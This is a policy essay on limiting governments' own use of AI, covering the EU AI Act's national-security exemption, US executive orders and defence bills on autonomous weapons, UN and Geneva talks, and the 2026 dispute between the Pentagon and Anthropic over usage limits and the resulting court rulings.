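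Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises a draft bill from Anthropic under which the Commerce Department could block a model only by asking a federal judge. It could do so only to avert a foreseeable disaster in the near future, with losses above $1 billion or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Anthropic has an obvious interest in such a high bar. Still, a rule on state use could borrow the requirement for a judge's approval by making an agency persuade a judge before it turns on a surveillance system, much as police already do for a wiretap.

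### Why fines and licences work poorly against a state

A fine on a company takes money from its owners, who can replace the managers, whereas a fine on a government agency moves public money from one account to another. If the fine comes out of the agency's budget, either the public gets less service or the legislature makes up the difference. Damages won against the US government usually come from the Judgment Fund, a standing Treasury account, so they may have little effect on the agency at fault.

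Public bodies can face smaller fines than private companies for breaking the same rules. In 2023 Britain's data-protection regulator fined the Ministry of Defence for revealing the email addresses of 265 Afghans who wanted to leave the country after the Taliban took over. The regulator set the fine at £700,000, then halved it under its policy of reducing fines for public bodies. Under the European Union's AI Act, a company that uses a banned system can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, while the EU's own institutions can be fined at most €1.5 million. Each member state decides how far to fine its own public authorities.

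Licensing works when the authority can refuse a licence and enforce the refusal. A regulator can keep a company's product off the market, but it can't shut down the army. In the United States, an official who refused to approve a military system would answer to the same president as the generals who wanted it. Approval is a stronger check when it comes from outside that chain of command, such as from a judge or a legislature that can withhold a programme's funding. Agencies also care whether they can use what they collect. American criminal courts often exclude evidence from an unlawful search, which can prevent a conviction.

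### Why it is hard to sue the US government

Under sovereign immunity, nobody can sue the state unless it consents. Congress consented in part through the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, which lets people claim compensation for many wrongs by federal employees. The Act excludes policy judgements, combat in wartime and injuries suffered abroad, so the family of someone killed by a mistaken strike in another country cannot claim under it. A separate law lets people ask a court to order an agency to stop doing something unlawful, but not to pay damages.

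A plaintiff also has to show a personal injury, a requirement lawyers call standing, and this is very hard when the surveillance is secret. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA*, lawyers, journalists and human-rights groups challenged a 2008 law that lets the government intercept foreigners' communications without individual warrants. They regularly spoke to people who were likely targets, and some had started flying abroad to meet sources rather than phone them. In 2013 the Supreme Court rejected their case by five votes to four because the injury was not "certainly impending". The majority reasoned that the injury would happen only if the government targeted the plaintiffs' contacts, used this law rather than another, got a special court's approval, succeeded in the interception and caught a conversation with the plaintiffs themselves. The cost of the flights didn't count as an injury,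 because the plaintiffs had chosen to spend the money to avoid a harm they couldn't prove was coming.

A few months later Edward Snowden, a contractor for the NSA, leaked a court order showing that the agency was collecting the call records of a phone company's customers. The American Civil Liberties Union was one of those customers, so it could now prove that the programme affected it. In 2015 an appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised the programme. Without the leak, the case would probably have failed for lack of that proof, as *Clapper* did.

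Even a plaintiff with good evidence can lose to the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence if disclosing it would endanger national security. The Supreme Court set out the modern version in a 1953 case brought by the widows of three civilians killed in a bomber crash, after the Air Force refused to give them the accident report. The report, which became public decades later, described maintenance failures, and the families saw no military secrets in it. The privilege can also end a case. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, sued the NSA over its tapping of internet cables. In 2021 an appeals court found that Wikimedia had enough evidence of interception to overcome the standing problem, but dismissed the suit because the government could not defend itself without revealing secrets.

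Congress can lower some of these barriers. It can waive immunity and let judges examine secret evidence in private. It can't abolish standing, which the Supreme Court derives from the Constitution, but it can make agencies notify people they spied on after an investigation ends. That notice would give people the proof they need for standing. The European Court of Human Rights is more lenient and sometimes lets people challenge a secret surveillance law without showing that anyone spied on them, especially if their own country offers no effective remedy. Where lawsuits fail, oversight depends mostly on auditors and inspectors.

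Private companies have no sovereign immunity or state secrets privilege of their own, but a company that works for the state can share the state's protection. In 2008, for example, Congress shielded phone companies from lawsuits over their help with warrantless wiretapping after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

### The security exemption in the EU's AI Act

Europeans have argued over the AI Act's exemption for national security because it covers private firms as well as the state. The Act, adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and puts heavy duties on others it classes as high-risk. It binds public bodies too, and it restricts police use of face recognition in public places. But Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, regardless of the type of entity" involved.

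*Recital 24* of the EU AI Act, part of the law's explanatory preamble, gives the reasons for exempting military and national security uses of AI. One is that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states alone. For the armed forces, the recital adds that international law is the more suitable framework for AI used in lethal force. For the intelligence services, it cites their special operational needs and the national rules that already apply to them.

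*Second-Order Impacts of Civil Artificial Intelligence Regulation on Defense*, an Atlantic Council paper (Cheverton 2025), says the Act could never have applied directly to military uses, because the EU has no authority over them. That is a strong reason for the EU not to write the rule, but it gives member states no reason to go without one. The recital doesn't require them to have national rules specifically on AI.

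In Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), Plixavra Vogiatzoglou writes that Article 2(3) of the Act arguably conflicts with case law that ranks above it. In a 2020 case brought by La Quadrature du Net, a French digital-rights group, the EU Court of Justice held that national security takes an activity out of EU law only when the state acts alone. If the state makes private companies take part, for example by ordering internet providers to keep customers' data, EU law still applies. Article 2(3) does not distinguish between these two situations.

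The court, however, was interpreting a directive that regulates phone and internet companies directly. In the same judgment, it noted that an older data-protection directive had excluded state security in general terms, whoever processed the data. That suggests legislators may exempt a type of activity rather than a type of body, as Article 2(3) does. The treaties also limit what the EU may regulate, but they don't oblige it to regulate everything else. And since intelligence services buy much of their software, a law that covered all their suppliers would in effect regulate the services too. The legal case for the exemption looks stronger than the case against it, though only the court can settle the question.

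The exemption is more troubling as policy, because nobody has clearly defined national security. Campaign groups fear that governments will stretch the exemption to cover border control. The court distinguishes a threat to national security, which must be serious and either present or foreseeable, from the general and permanent risk of crime and disorder, which is a matter of public security. A company selling software can't know which of the two its customer will be dealing with a year later. Other laws still apply, which limits the damage. Verfassungsblog argues that EU data-protection law still covers personal data collected by private companies or the police when an intelligence service uses it.

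The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024. The convention is stricter on governments than on companies in one respect, because countries that join must apply it to public authorities and firms acting for them, but have more freedom in how they deal with other firms. However, they do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, and it does not cover national defence at all. The text says that exempt security activities must still respect international human-rights law. Vogiatzoglou finds the exemption hard to justify, since the Council's own European Convention on Human Rights has no such exemption.

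China regulates companies closely, but Cheverton found in 2025 that no existing or proposed Chinese regulation covered the government's own use of AI, whether civilian or military.

### One camera system, two customers

Suppose a French company sells a chain of shops a camera system that recognises people previously caught stealing. The AI Act classes this use of facial recognition as high-risk. Once the Act's duties for high-risk systems take effect, the company will have to manage the system's risks, meet accuracy standards and list it in a public EU database. The shops also have to obey data-protection law, which is strict about facial data. Spain's regulator fined the supermarket chain Mercadona about €2.5 million in 2021 over a similar system.

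The French intelligence service then buys the same product to look for suspected terrorists. Under Recital 24, a system sold for civilian purposes falls outside the Act when someone uses it for national security, with or without modification. The service could add a million faces and loosen the matching threshold, which would produce many more false matches, and the Act would not require it to retest the system. If the service later lent the system to the police for a robbery investigation, the Act would apply to that use, and the police would have to make sure the system complied.

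Verfassungsblog predicts that companies selling to both civilian customers and intelligence services will build two versions, one that complies with the Act and one that does not. That seems too pessimistic. Companies can legally sell the civilian version to both, so they have reason to build another only if the intelligence service wants something the Act restricts.

In the United States, the shops would face the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices. In 2023 it banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition for security, after the company's system had produced thousands of false matches. The commission has no such power over an intelligence agency. Once the agency runs the cameras, they become part of a national security system, which US law regulates separately from civilian systems. According to the House Republican Policy Committee's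 *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security EO One Pager* (2026), the definition includes any system involved in intelligence activities that the government runs or that someone else runs on its behalf. The agency doesn't have to list the cameras in a public inventory, so a traveller it wrongly matched might never find out.

### How civilian rules reach the armed forces anyway

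Cheverton warns defence officials not to rely on exemptions, because military and civilian AI come from the same companies. If civilian rules make a general-purpose model worse or keep it out of Europe, the army can't buy the better version either. Courts may also interpret civilian law in ways that restrict security agencies, for instance in domestic counterterrorism, and suppliers pass the costs of compliance on to every customer. Cheverton also worries that a public register of AI models could show an enemy which ones a secret military tool is built on.

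The paper, which the AI company PrimerAI sponsored, lists possible effects rather than measured ones and doesn't identify any military capability that Europe lost because of the AI Act. CNAS's *The EU AI Act could hurt military innovation in Europe* (2024) made much the same prediction before the law took effect. The mechanism is still plausible, and some of it helps the armed forces. A model that a developer has tested thoroughly for civilian customers is a safer starting point for a military one, and Cheverton herself urges defence ministries to adopt civilian standards and testing tools where they can.

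But this spillover is not a reliable substitute for rules on state use, because civilian rules mostly affect a product before the agency gets it. In the camera example, they might ensure that the system recognises faces accurately in a shop, but they would not govern whose faces the intelligence service put on its list or what happened to someone after a match.

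## Choosing between executive order, statute and international agreement

A government that wants limits on its own use of AI mostly has to write them itself. In the United States, the president can issue an executive order, Congress can pass a statute, or the country can reach an agreement with other countries. The choice affects how long a rule, such as a requirement that a person approve every strike, would last and who could enforce it.

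| | Presidential order | Statute | International agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes it | The president alone | Both houses of Congress and the president, or two-thirds of each house over a veto | Governments; a treaty also needs two-thirds of the US Senate |
| How fast | Weeks or months | Most of a year, if it is part of the annual defence bill | 14 months for the 1997 landmine ban; more than 12 years so far for autonomous weapons |
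| Who can undo it | Any later president, by signature | Congress, by passing another law | Each state for itself, usually after giving notice |
| Who can enforce it | The president and agency heads | Congress, through budgets and hearings, and courts where someone can sue | Other states, mostly by protesting or dropping their own restraint |

### Presidential orders

President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 in October 2024. It came with a separate framework of rules for agencies that use AI in national security systems.

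The framework banned some uses outright. Agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights such as free speech, to infer someone's religion or politics from biometric data alone, or to make the final decision on a person's immigration status. They also had to keep a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. Other bans were conditional. For example, an agency could use AI to estimate how many civilians a strike would kill only after rigorous testing and with trained people overseeing it.

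A second list covered "high-impact" uses, such as identifying people in real time from their faces before a military or police action, or labelling someone a suspected terrorist. Before such a use, an agency had to weigh the benefits against the risks, test the system in realistic conditions and have it reviewed by people who had not built it. It also had to train the operators and give staff a way to report misuse. Toh (2025) points out in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* that agencies had sweeping discretion to waive these safeguards.

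NSM-25 lasted just over 19 months. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, which cancelled it along with its "associated guidance". The new memorandum has four pillars:

- **Adoption.** Agencies must look for uses of AI, remove unnecessary barriers and give staff the most advanced models "without delay".
- **Adaptation.** They should adapt commercial or open-source AI, and build or customise their own where security or the mission makes a commercial product unsuitable.
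- **Assurance.** Systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and agencies must test them.
- **Accountability.** Agencies may not use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and commanders and agency heads answer for compliance.

These requirements are looser than they sound. The White House defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A weapon that fires by itself while an operator watches would meet that definition, so requiring controllability does not ensure that a person approves anything in advance.

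The memorandum left most of the detail to later documents. By 3 September, 90 days after the signing, the Pentagon was to update its directive on autonomous weapons, and other officials were to issue a policy on AI in national security systems and a classified annex. Standard testing methods and a joint strategy on AI risk were due a month later. The policy on national security systems matters most for the safeguards in the Biden framework. Under the memorandum, the policy's drafters are to stay close to the rules for civilian agencies, which already require testing, impact assessments and human oversight for high-impact AI. Doing so would restore much of what NSM-25 required. But the instruction applies only "to the extent appropriate", so the drafters can leave out whatever they think unsuitable.

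A missed deadline carries no penalty, and outsiders can't check a classified annex. Under a 2023 law, the Pentagon must tell the congressional defence committees within 30 days if it changes the directive on autonomous weapons, but the law doesn't require it to tell the public. Anyone who relies on the directive's 2023 text should first check whether a newer version has replaced it.

The memorandum ends with a clause stating that it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. A person whom an agency tracked in violation of the memorandum would therefore have to find another law to sue under. Almost every presidential order has such a clause, so it is not a sign of bad faith.

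EPIC, a privacy group, objects that NSPM-11 provides no framework to replace the one it cancelled. It also criticises the memorandum's references to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", because constitutional rights protect many noncitizens too. A president can't narrow those rights through wording, but an immigration officer who takes instructions from the memorandum might well follow it as written. The White House's fact sheet describes NSM-25 as an outdated document that burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and left troops dependent on single suppliers. Some who favour limits on military AI also saw merit in the change. Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, written for ARI, the advocacy group that polled Americans on the subject, gives a favourable account. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive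 shift in priority from governance to speed.

EPIC's argument about the text is stronger, since a ban on "unlawful" surveillance is much vaguer than a list of forbidden uses. The fact sheet gives no example of a useful system that the old rules kept out of use. But the old rules never offered much protection, because agencies could waive them and a new president could cancel them with a signature.

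A president can issue an executive order without 60 votes in the Senate, use it to cover classified programmes in detail, and correct mistakes in it within weeks. Orders therefore suit testing methods and technical standards, which need frequent revision. They work poorly as limits on the president's own conduct, because the president can cancel them in private. An order against using AI surveillance on political opponents, for example, would give those opponents very little protection from the president who issued it.

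### Acts of Congress

The Constitution gives Congress the power to make rules for the armed forces, and Congress has used that power to turn a presidential limit into law. In 2009 President Obama ordered interrogators to use only the methods in the Army's field manual, which excludes waterboarding. Congress included the limit in the defence bill of 2015. Donald Trump had campaigned on bringing waterboarding back, but when he took office in 2017 he could cancel only Obama's order, not the statute.

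The defence act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires intelligence agencies to track the performance of their AI systems, including their safety, fairness and lawfulness. It also requires the Pentagon to report to Congress whenever it waives its directive on autonomous weapons. Toh called the intelligence provisions "threadbare" compared with NSM-25. Six months later, NSM-25 was no longer in force, but the intelligence provisions were still law.

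The bill for fiscal 2027 could go much further. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on 10 June 2026, five days after NSPM-11, and approved it by 18 votes to 9, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the AI provisions would write the directive's review of autonomous weapons into law, require human supervision and a way to stop the weapon, bar AI from the decision to launch a nuclear weapon, and create a repository of incidents. They would also urge the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

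Most of the text comes from a bill that two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, introduced on 8 June. As introduced, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026) sorts weapons and other AI systems into two levels of risk. An under secretary would review each system before development and again before the armed forces field it, and each approval would last three years. The Pentagon would report to Congress every year until 2037. The bill exempts ten categories of system, including some supervised defences against incoming missiles.

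The bill also shows how putting a directive into law can change it. The 2023 directive requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon that needs this review. The bill gives the task to the under secretary for research and engineering, who is also responsible for developing new military technology. The under secretary must consult one other official before fielding the weapon. On this point, the statute would be more durable than the directive but a weaker check.

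A court might also strike down the clause letting the Pentagon field certain weapons without continuous human monitoring if it notifies the congressional defence committees and none of them objects within 30 days. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983) the Supreme Court held that Congress can't block executive action in this way without passing a law, so an administration could treat an objection as advice. To give the committees real control, a drafter could make the permission lapse unless Congress passes a law approving it, or withhold the programme's money until Congress does so.

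Other Democrats had introduced rival bills. Kirsten Gillibrand's would also keep AI out of nuclear targeting, and Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin each had a separate proposal. Mark Kelly worked on another with Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The committee adopted substantial parts of it, including language that O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, describe as keeping humans in authority over lethal force. The Arms Control Association finds the committee's text less specific on domestic surveillance than the other Democratic proposals. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, also see important gaps in senators' proposals for protecting civilians. But the Republican majority accepted the Coons-Reed text into the bill, and it might not have accepted a stricter one.

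By contrast, the version of the House bill that the armed services committee approved in June, by 44 votes to 12, would set up a programme for reporting AI incidents and security flaws and a framework for getting new models into service quickly, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. The full House passed the bill on 22 July, mostly along party lines. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, gives the vote as 216 to 212, but MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* gives it as 219 to 206.

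The Senate's own bill never reached the floor because a motion to begin debate on 14 July got only 50 of the 60 votes it needed. Democrats blocked it over the war with Iran and the overall level of spending, which were unrelated to the AI provisions. An AI clause that might never get a vote of its own can become law as part of a trillion-dollar bill that passes nearly every year, but it can also be held up by disputes about other parts of the bill or other issues entirely.

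Staff from the two chambers began merging their bills in September anyway. Democrats won both houses in the November elections, but Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) said a compromise would probably still become law. The senior Democrat on the House committee, however, was unsure that President Trump would sign it. On 3 December the Republican leader in the Senate, John Thune, started the process for a vote on a package that might include the defence bill. *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (Richman, 2026) reported that negotiators were still working on the text, which Thune hoped to release that weekend.

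Until the negotiated text of the defense bill appears, nobody outside the negotiations can know which AI provisions remain. Provisions in the committee's draft could still be dropped. The draft also called for a new military command for autonomous systems, and in early December Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported that support for the command was doubtful. If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

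Even a strict statute may achieve little if Congress doesn't fund the office that carries it out. The committee's text relies on the Pentagon's office of operational testing to confirm that AI systems work in realistic conditions against an adapting enemy. The Arms Control Association notes that the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

### International agreements

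An international agreement is the only one of the three instruments that can limit a rival's actions. It can be a binding treaty or a political declaration. Governments can endorse or abandon a declaration quickly, and a treaty is only somewhat harder to leave. Between December 2025 and February 2026, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines because they feared Russia.

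The UN General Assembly can't make binding law on weapons, but its votes show fairly well what each government wants. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes on each text before the full Assembly does.

| Vote | Subject | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly, December 2024 | Military AI in general | 159 | 2 (North Korea, Russia) | 5 |
| General Assembly, December 2024 | Autonomous weapons | 166 | 3 (Belarus, North Korea, Russia) | 15 |
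| First Committee, November 2025 | Autonomous weapons | 156 | 5, including Russia and the United States | 8 |
| First Committee, November 2025 | Risks of AI in nuclear command | 115 | 8, including Russia and the United States | 44 |

The United States voted for the 2024 UN resolution on autonomous weapons but, after a change of president, voted against its 2025 successor. The resolution on nuclear command had much less support than those on autonomous weapons, and Russia and the United States, which together hold most of the world's nuclear weapons, opposed it. In October 2026, 163 states backed a UN First Committee text calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons.

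Support has also fallen at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which produce political declarations. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to action at the first summit in The Hague in 2023. A similar number endorsed a longer document in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a list of 20 principles, and the United States and China, which have the most military AI, did not sign. Declarations have some use for trying out wording, but they do not bind the countries that sign them.

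The Non-Proliferation Treaty has a wide membership, but it would be a difficult place to put a rule on AI in nuclear command. Its members hold a review conference about every five years, most recently in New York in April and May 2026. The conferences work by consensus, and those of 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed document. Even an agreed document would be only a political commitment. Amending the treaty would require the agreement of a majority of members, including all five recognized nuclear powers. India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

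The most advanced talks concern autonomous weapons and take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that before the review conference of November 2026, a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible set of rules but not on whether they should be binding. In September, American and Russian delegates had spent about 15 hours editing the draft of these elements and removed a requirement for a human to check targets identified by AI before a strike, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*.

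The conference's Swiss chair proposed two years of negotiations on a binding protocol. The United States wanted five more years of expert work towards a non-binding document. Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028*, a newsletter that compares press accounts of the talks, reports that some formal sessions were cancelled because of Russian objections over procedure, and that diplomats accused Russia of deliberately wasting time. Early on 21 November, after some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate", the parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus over two years. At the end, the experts can recommend whether it should be binding.

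Officials and campaigners read this outcome differently. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, and the coalition Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", as Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports. The critics' view seems more accurate, because any of the 128 parties can block a text, and this obstacle, which stopped a negotiating mandate in 2026, will remain in 2028. The convention's last new protocol dates from 2003.

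States did not divide simply into great powers and everyone else. RBC-Ukraine, citing *The Guardian*, lists China, Iran and Ukraine among the states that supported a new protocol or were ready to, and Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among those that preferred a non-binding text. Accounts conflict on France and Germany, which another outlet counted among the states calling for a timetable towards binding rules. A state can support a protocol because it expects others to block it, so these declarations are weak evidence of what any state would ratify.

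The United States preferred non-binding rules. It argued in its working paper that governments can adopt and update them faster as technology changes, and that a treaty would put the countries that ratify it under different law from those that don't. The first argument is sound for technical standards but weaker for basic limits, which seldom need updating. The record of REAIM also shows that governments can easily drop rules that are easy to update.

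States that want a binding treaty could avoid the veto in Geneva by writing one among themselves, as others did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. But the main producers of autonomous weapons would probably stay out, so the treaty would change little at first. Supporters hope it would shame the others. Banner and Backbone makes this case using the example of landmines. The United States never joined the ban, but it stopped deploying landmines for a time and reduced its stockpile. Later changes in American policy make the example less encouraging. The policy was stricter under Obama, looser under Trump and stricter again under Biden, who nevertheless sent anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in 2024.

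### Why software limits are hard to verify

States are more willing to give up a weapon if they can check that their rivals have given it up too. They can check missiles fairly well. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two sides watched each other's silos and submarines by satellite, exchanged lists of their weapons, and could each carry out up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Verification worked while both sides kept to the treaty because missiles are large and expensive, and a state can't quickly build hundreds in secret.

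An agreement between two states that no drone may attack until an operator approves the target would be hard to verify. An inspector could visit a base and find an approval step in every drone's software, and the host could remove it with an update the next day. Satellite images would not reveal the change, and the damage from a strike would not show whether an operator had approved it. The inspector could ask to examine the code at any time, but even an honest host would have good reason to refuse, because an enemy who has read the code knows how to fool the drone.

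There are partial remedies. Each drone could keep a log of who approved what, and its owner could regularly give the other side a digital fingerprint of the log, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters an entry. After a disputed strike, the owner would hand over the log, and the other side could check that nobody had changed it since the fingerprint was made. This would let the owner keep the rest of the code secret, but it can't reveal an entry that was false when it was made, or a second fleet that keeps no logs. Negotiators can also limit hardware that tends to accompany the software they care about, such as launchers, or require a physical key in a launch circuit. Hardware limits are easier to check, but they also restrict weapons that obey the rule.

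States have sometimes signed arms treaties with no means of checking compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme for years after joining it. States could break an unverified ban on autonomous attack in the same way, and they would need far fewer people and buildings to do it.

### When one state should limit itself alone

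Verification matters only if the value of a rule depends on what the rival does. Suppose that a rule saves a state an amount *a* by preventing its own accidents. If the rival doesn't follow the rule, the state loses *d* in military advantage. If the rival does follow it, that loss disappears and the state gains *r* from facing a less accident-prone opponent. Let *s* be the probability that the rival follows. The rule is then worth adopting if

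*a* + *sr* > (1 − *s*)*d*.

A state is better off adopting a safety rule, even if its rival is certain to ignore it, when the rule prevents more harm at home than the advantage it gives the rival. A ban on letting software order a nuclear launch probably meets this test, since an accidental launch would be a catastrophe for the country that made it and requiring a human decision gives up little. Most rules on domestic surveillance probably meet it too, because they give a rival almost no advantage. A state can adopt such rules by itself, without inspectors.

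A rule that ships must wait for human approval before shooting at incoming missiles could cause a ship to be sunk during the delay. With invented values of 2 for *a*, 10 for *d* and 3 for *r*, the rule is worth adopting only if the chance that the rival follows is above about 62%. Few governments could be that confident, because they can't inspect the rival's software.

In 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for a treaty. His advisers thought the weapons were of little use to a country with nuclear arms, and that the American programme might encourage poorer states to copy it. The decision's value did not depend on Soviet restraint, so later Soviet cheating did not make it a mistake. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from abroad and from ships, and Mikhail Gorbachev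 announced similar cuts eight days later. This exchange was much faster than negotiating a treaty, but both leaders already wanted to reduce these weapons, and neither side could fully check what the other did.

Legislators can enact limits that benefit their country whatever its rivals do without waiting for an international agreement. They can make other limits conditional on rivals' restraint. When countries joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol against chemical and biological warfare, many reserved the right to use such weapons against an enemy that used them first. A statute on autonomous weapons could similarly set a limit that Congress may suspend if a rival gains an advantage by ignoring it.

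## Relying on suppliers' terms of use in place of public rules

A statute on military AI can take years to pass, and until then the only written limit on some uses may be in a contract. AI companies attach usage policies to their models, and an agency that buys access agrees to follow them. Two lines in Anthropic's policy restricted the Pentagon more tightly than American law did. The Pentagon tried to remove those lines in 2026, and what happened is the best evidence so far of whether a supplier's terms can substitute for a public rule.

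### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's policy for military customers was looser than its public one. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon worked under those terms, gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

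That autumn Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on a new military platform, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this demand general policy by ordering officials to put an any-lawful-use clause into every contract for AI services. The clause lets the government use a supplier's AI for anything the law allows. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but refused to drop the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

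On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept. If he refused, the Pentagon would declare the company a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created in 2010 to keep hostile suppliers from planting malicious code in defence systems. Hegseth said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions, which would treat the company as essential to national security rather than a danger to it.

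Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company, including work unrelated to defence. He signed the formal papers on 3 March, relying on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

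### What each side argued

Amodei gave a different reason for each limit. He told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that mistakes could have grave consequences. On surveillance, he argued that AI allows things existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Better models could eventually resolve the concern about reliability, but they would make the concern about surveillance worse. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it could not accept the limits.

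The Pentagon objected less to the content of the limits than to a company setting them. WFMD reported that its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations and said such decisions belonged to the president and the American people, not to "unelected tech executives". *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from the America First Policy Institute, adds the practical argument that a supplier creates uncertainty in military operations if it reserves control over lawful uses of an essential system.

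The worry about a veto had some basis. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that officials would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of the limits. Under a fixed ban, a commander knows in advance what the software may not be used for, but a call during an operation would give the company a part in the decision. The Pentagon could have avoided such calls, however, by using other software for the restricted tasks, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any operational role beyond its usage policy.

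The Pentagon's alternative, a clause allowing any lawful use, prohibits only what the law already prohibits. The law still lets agencies buy data that they would need a warrant to collect directly, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive on autonomous weapons.

### What the courts decided

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Lin blocked the measures on 26 March with a preliminary injunction, which applies while the case continues. She wrote that if the concern was the chain of command, the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude". Michael called the decision "a disgrace", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, declined to suspend the designation made under the other statute. The judges thought a limited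 financial risk to one company mattered less than keeping courts out of military purchasing during a war, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public, and the Fifth Amendment's due process clause by blacklisting it without notice or a chance to respond. She also found that Hegseth had misused the 2010 statute, which covers an "adversary" who might secretly sabotage a system, not a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. He had failed to tell Congress what milder measures he had considered, which the statute required him to do. The government's lawyers conceded that no law allowed him to order contractors to cut all ties with the company.

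Much of the case concerned what Anthropic can do to a model after delivering it. Michael warned in a memo that the company might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation. The undisputed evidence showed that it can't, because a delivered model does not change and Anthropic has no access to it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new version before using it. The government then argued that Anthropic might hide something in a future version. Its lawyers called AI models too enormous and opaque to check the way the Pentagon checks hardware, according to *Judge*, an Associated Press report on the ruling (Huamani, 2026). That is a real problem, but the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other company's model.

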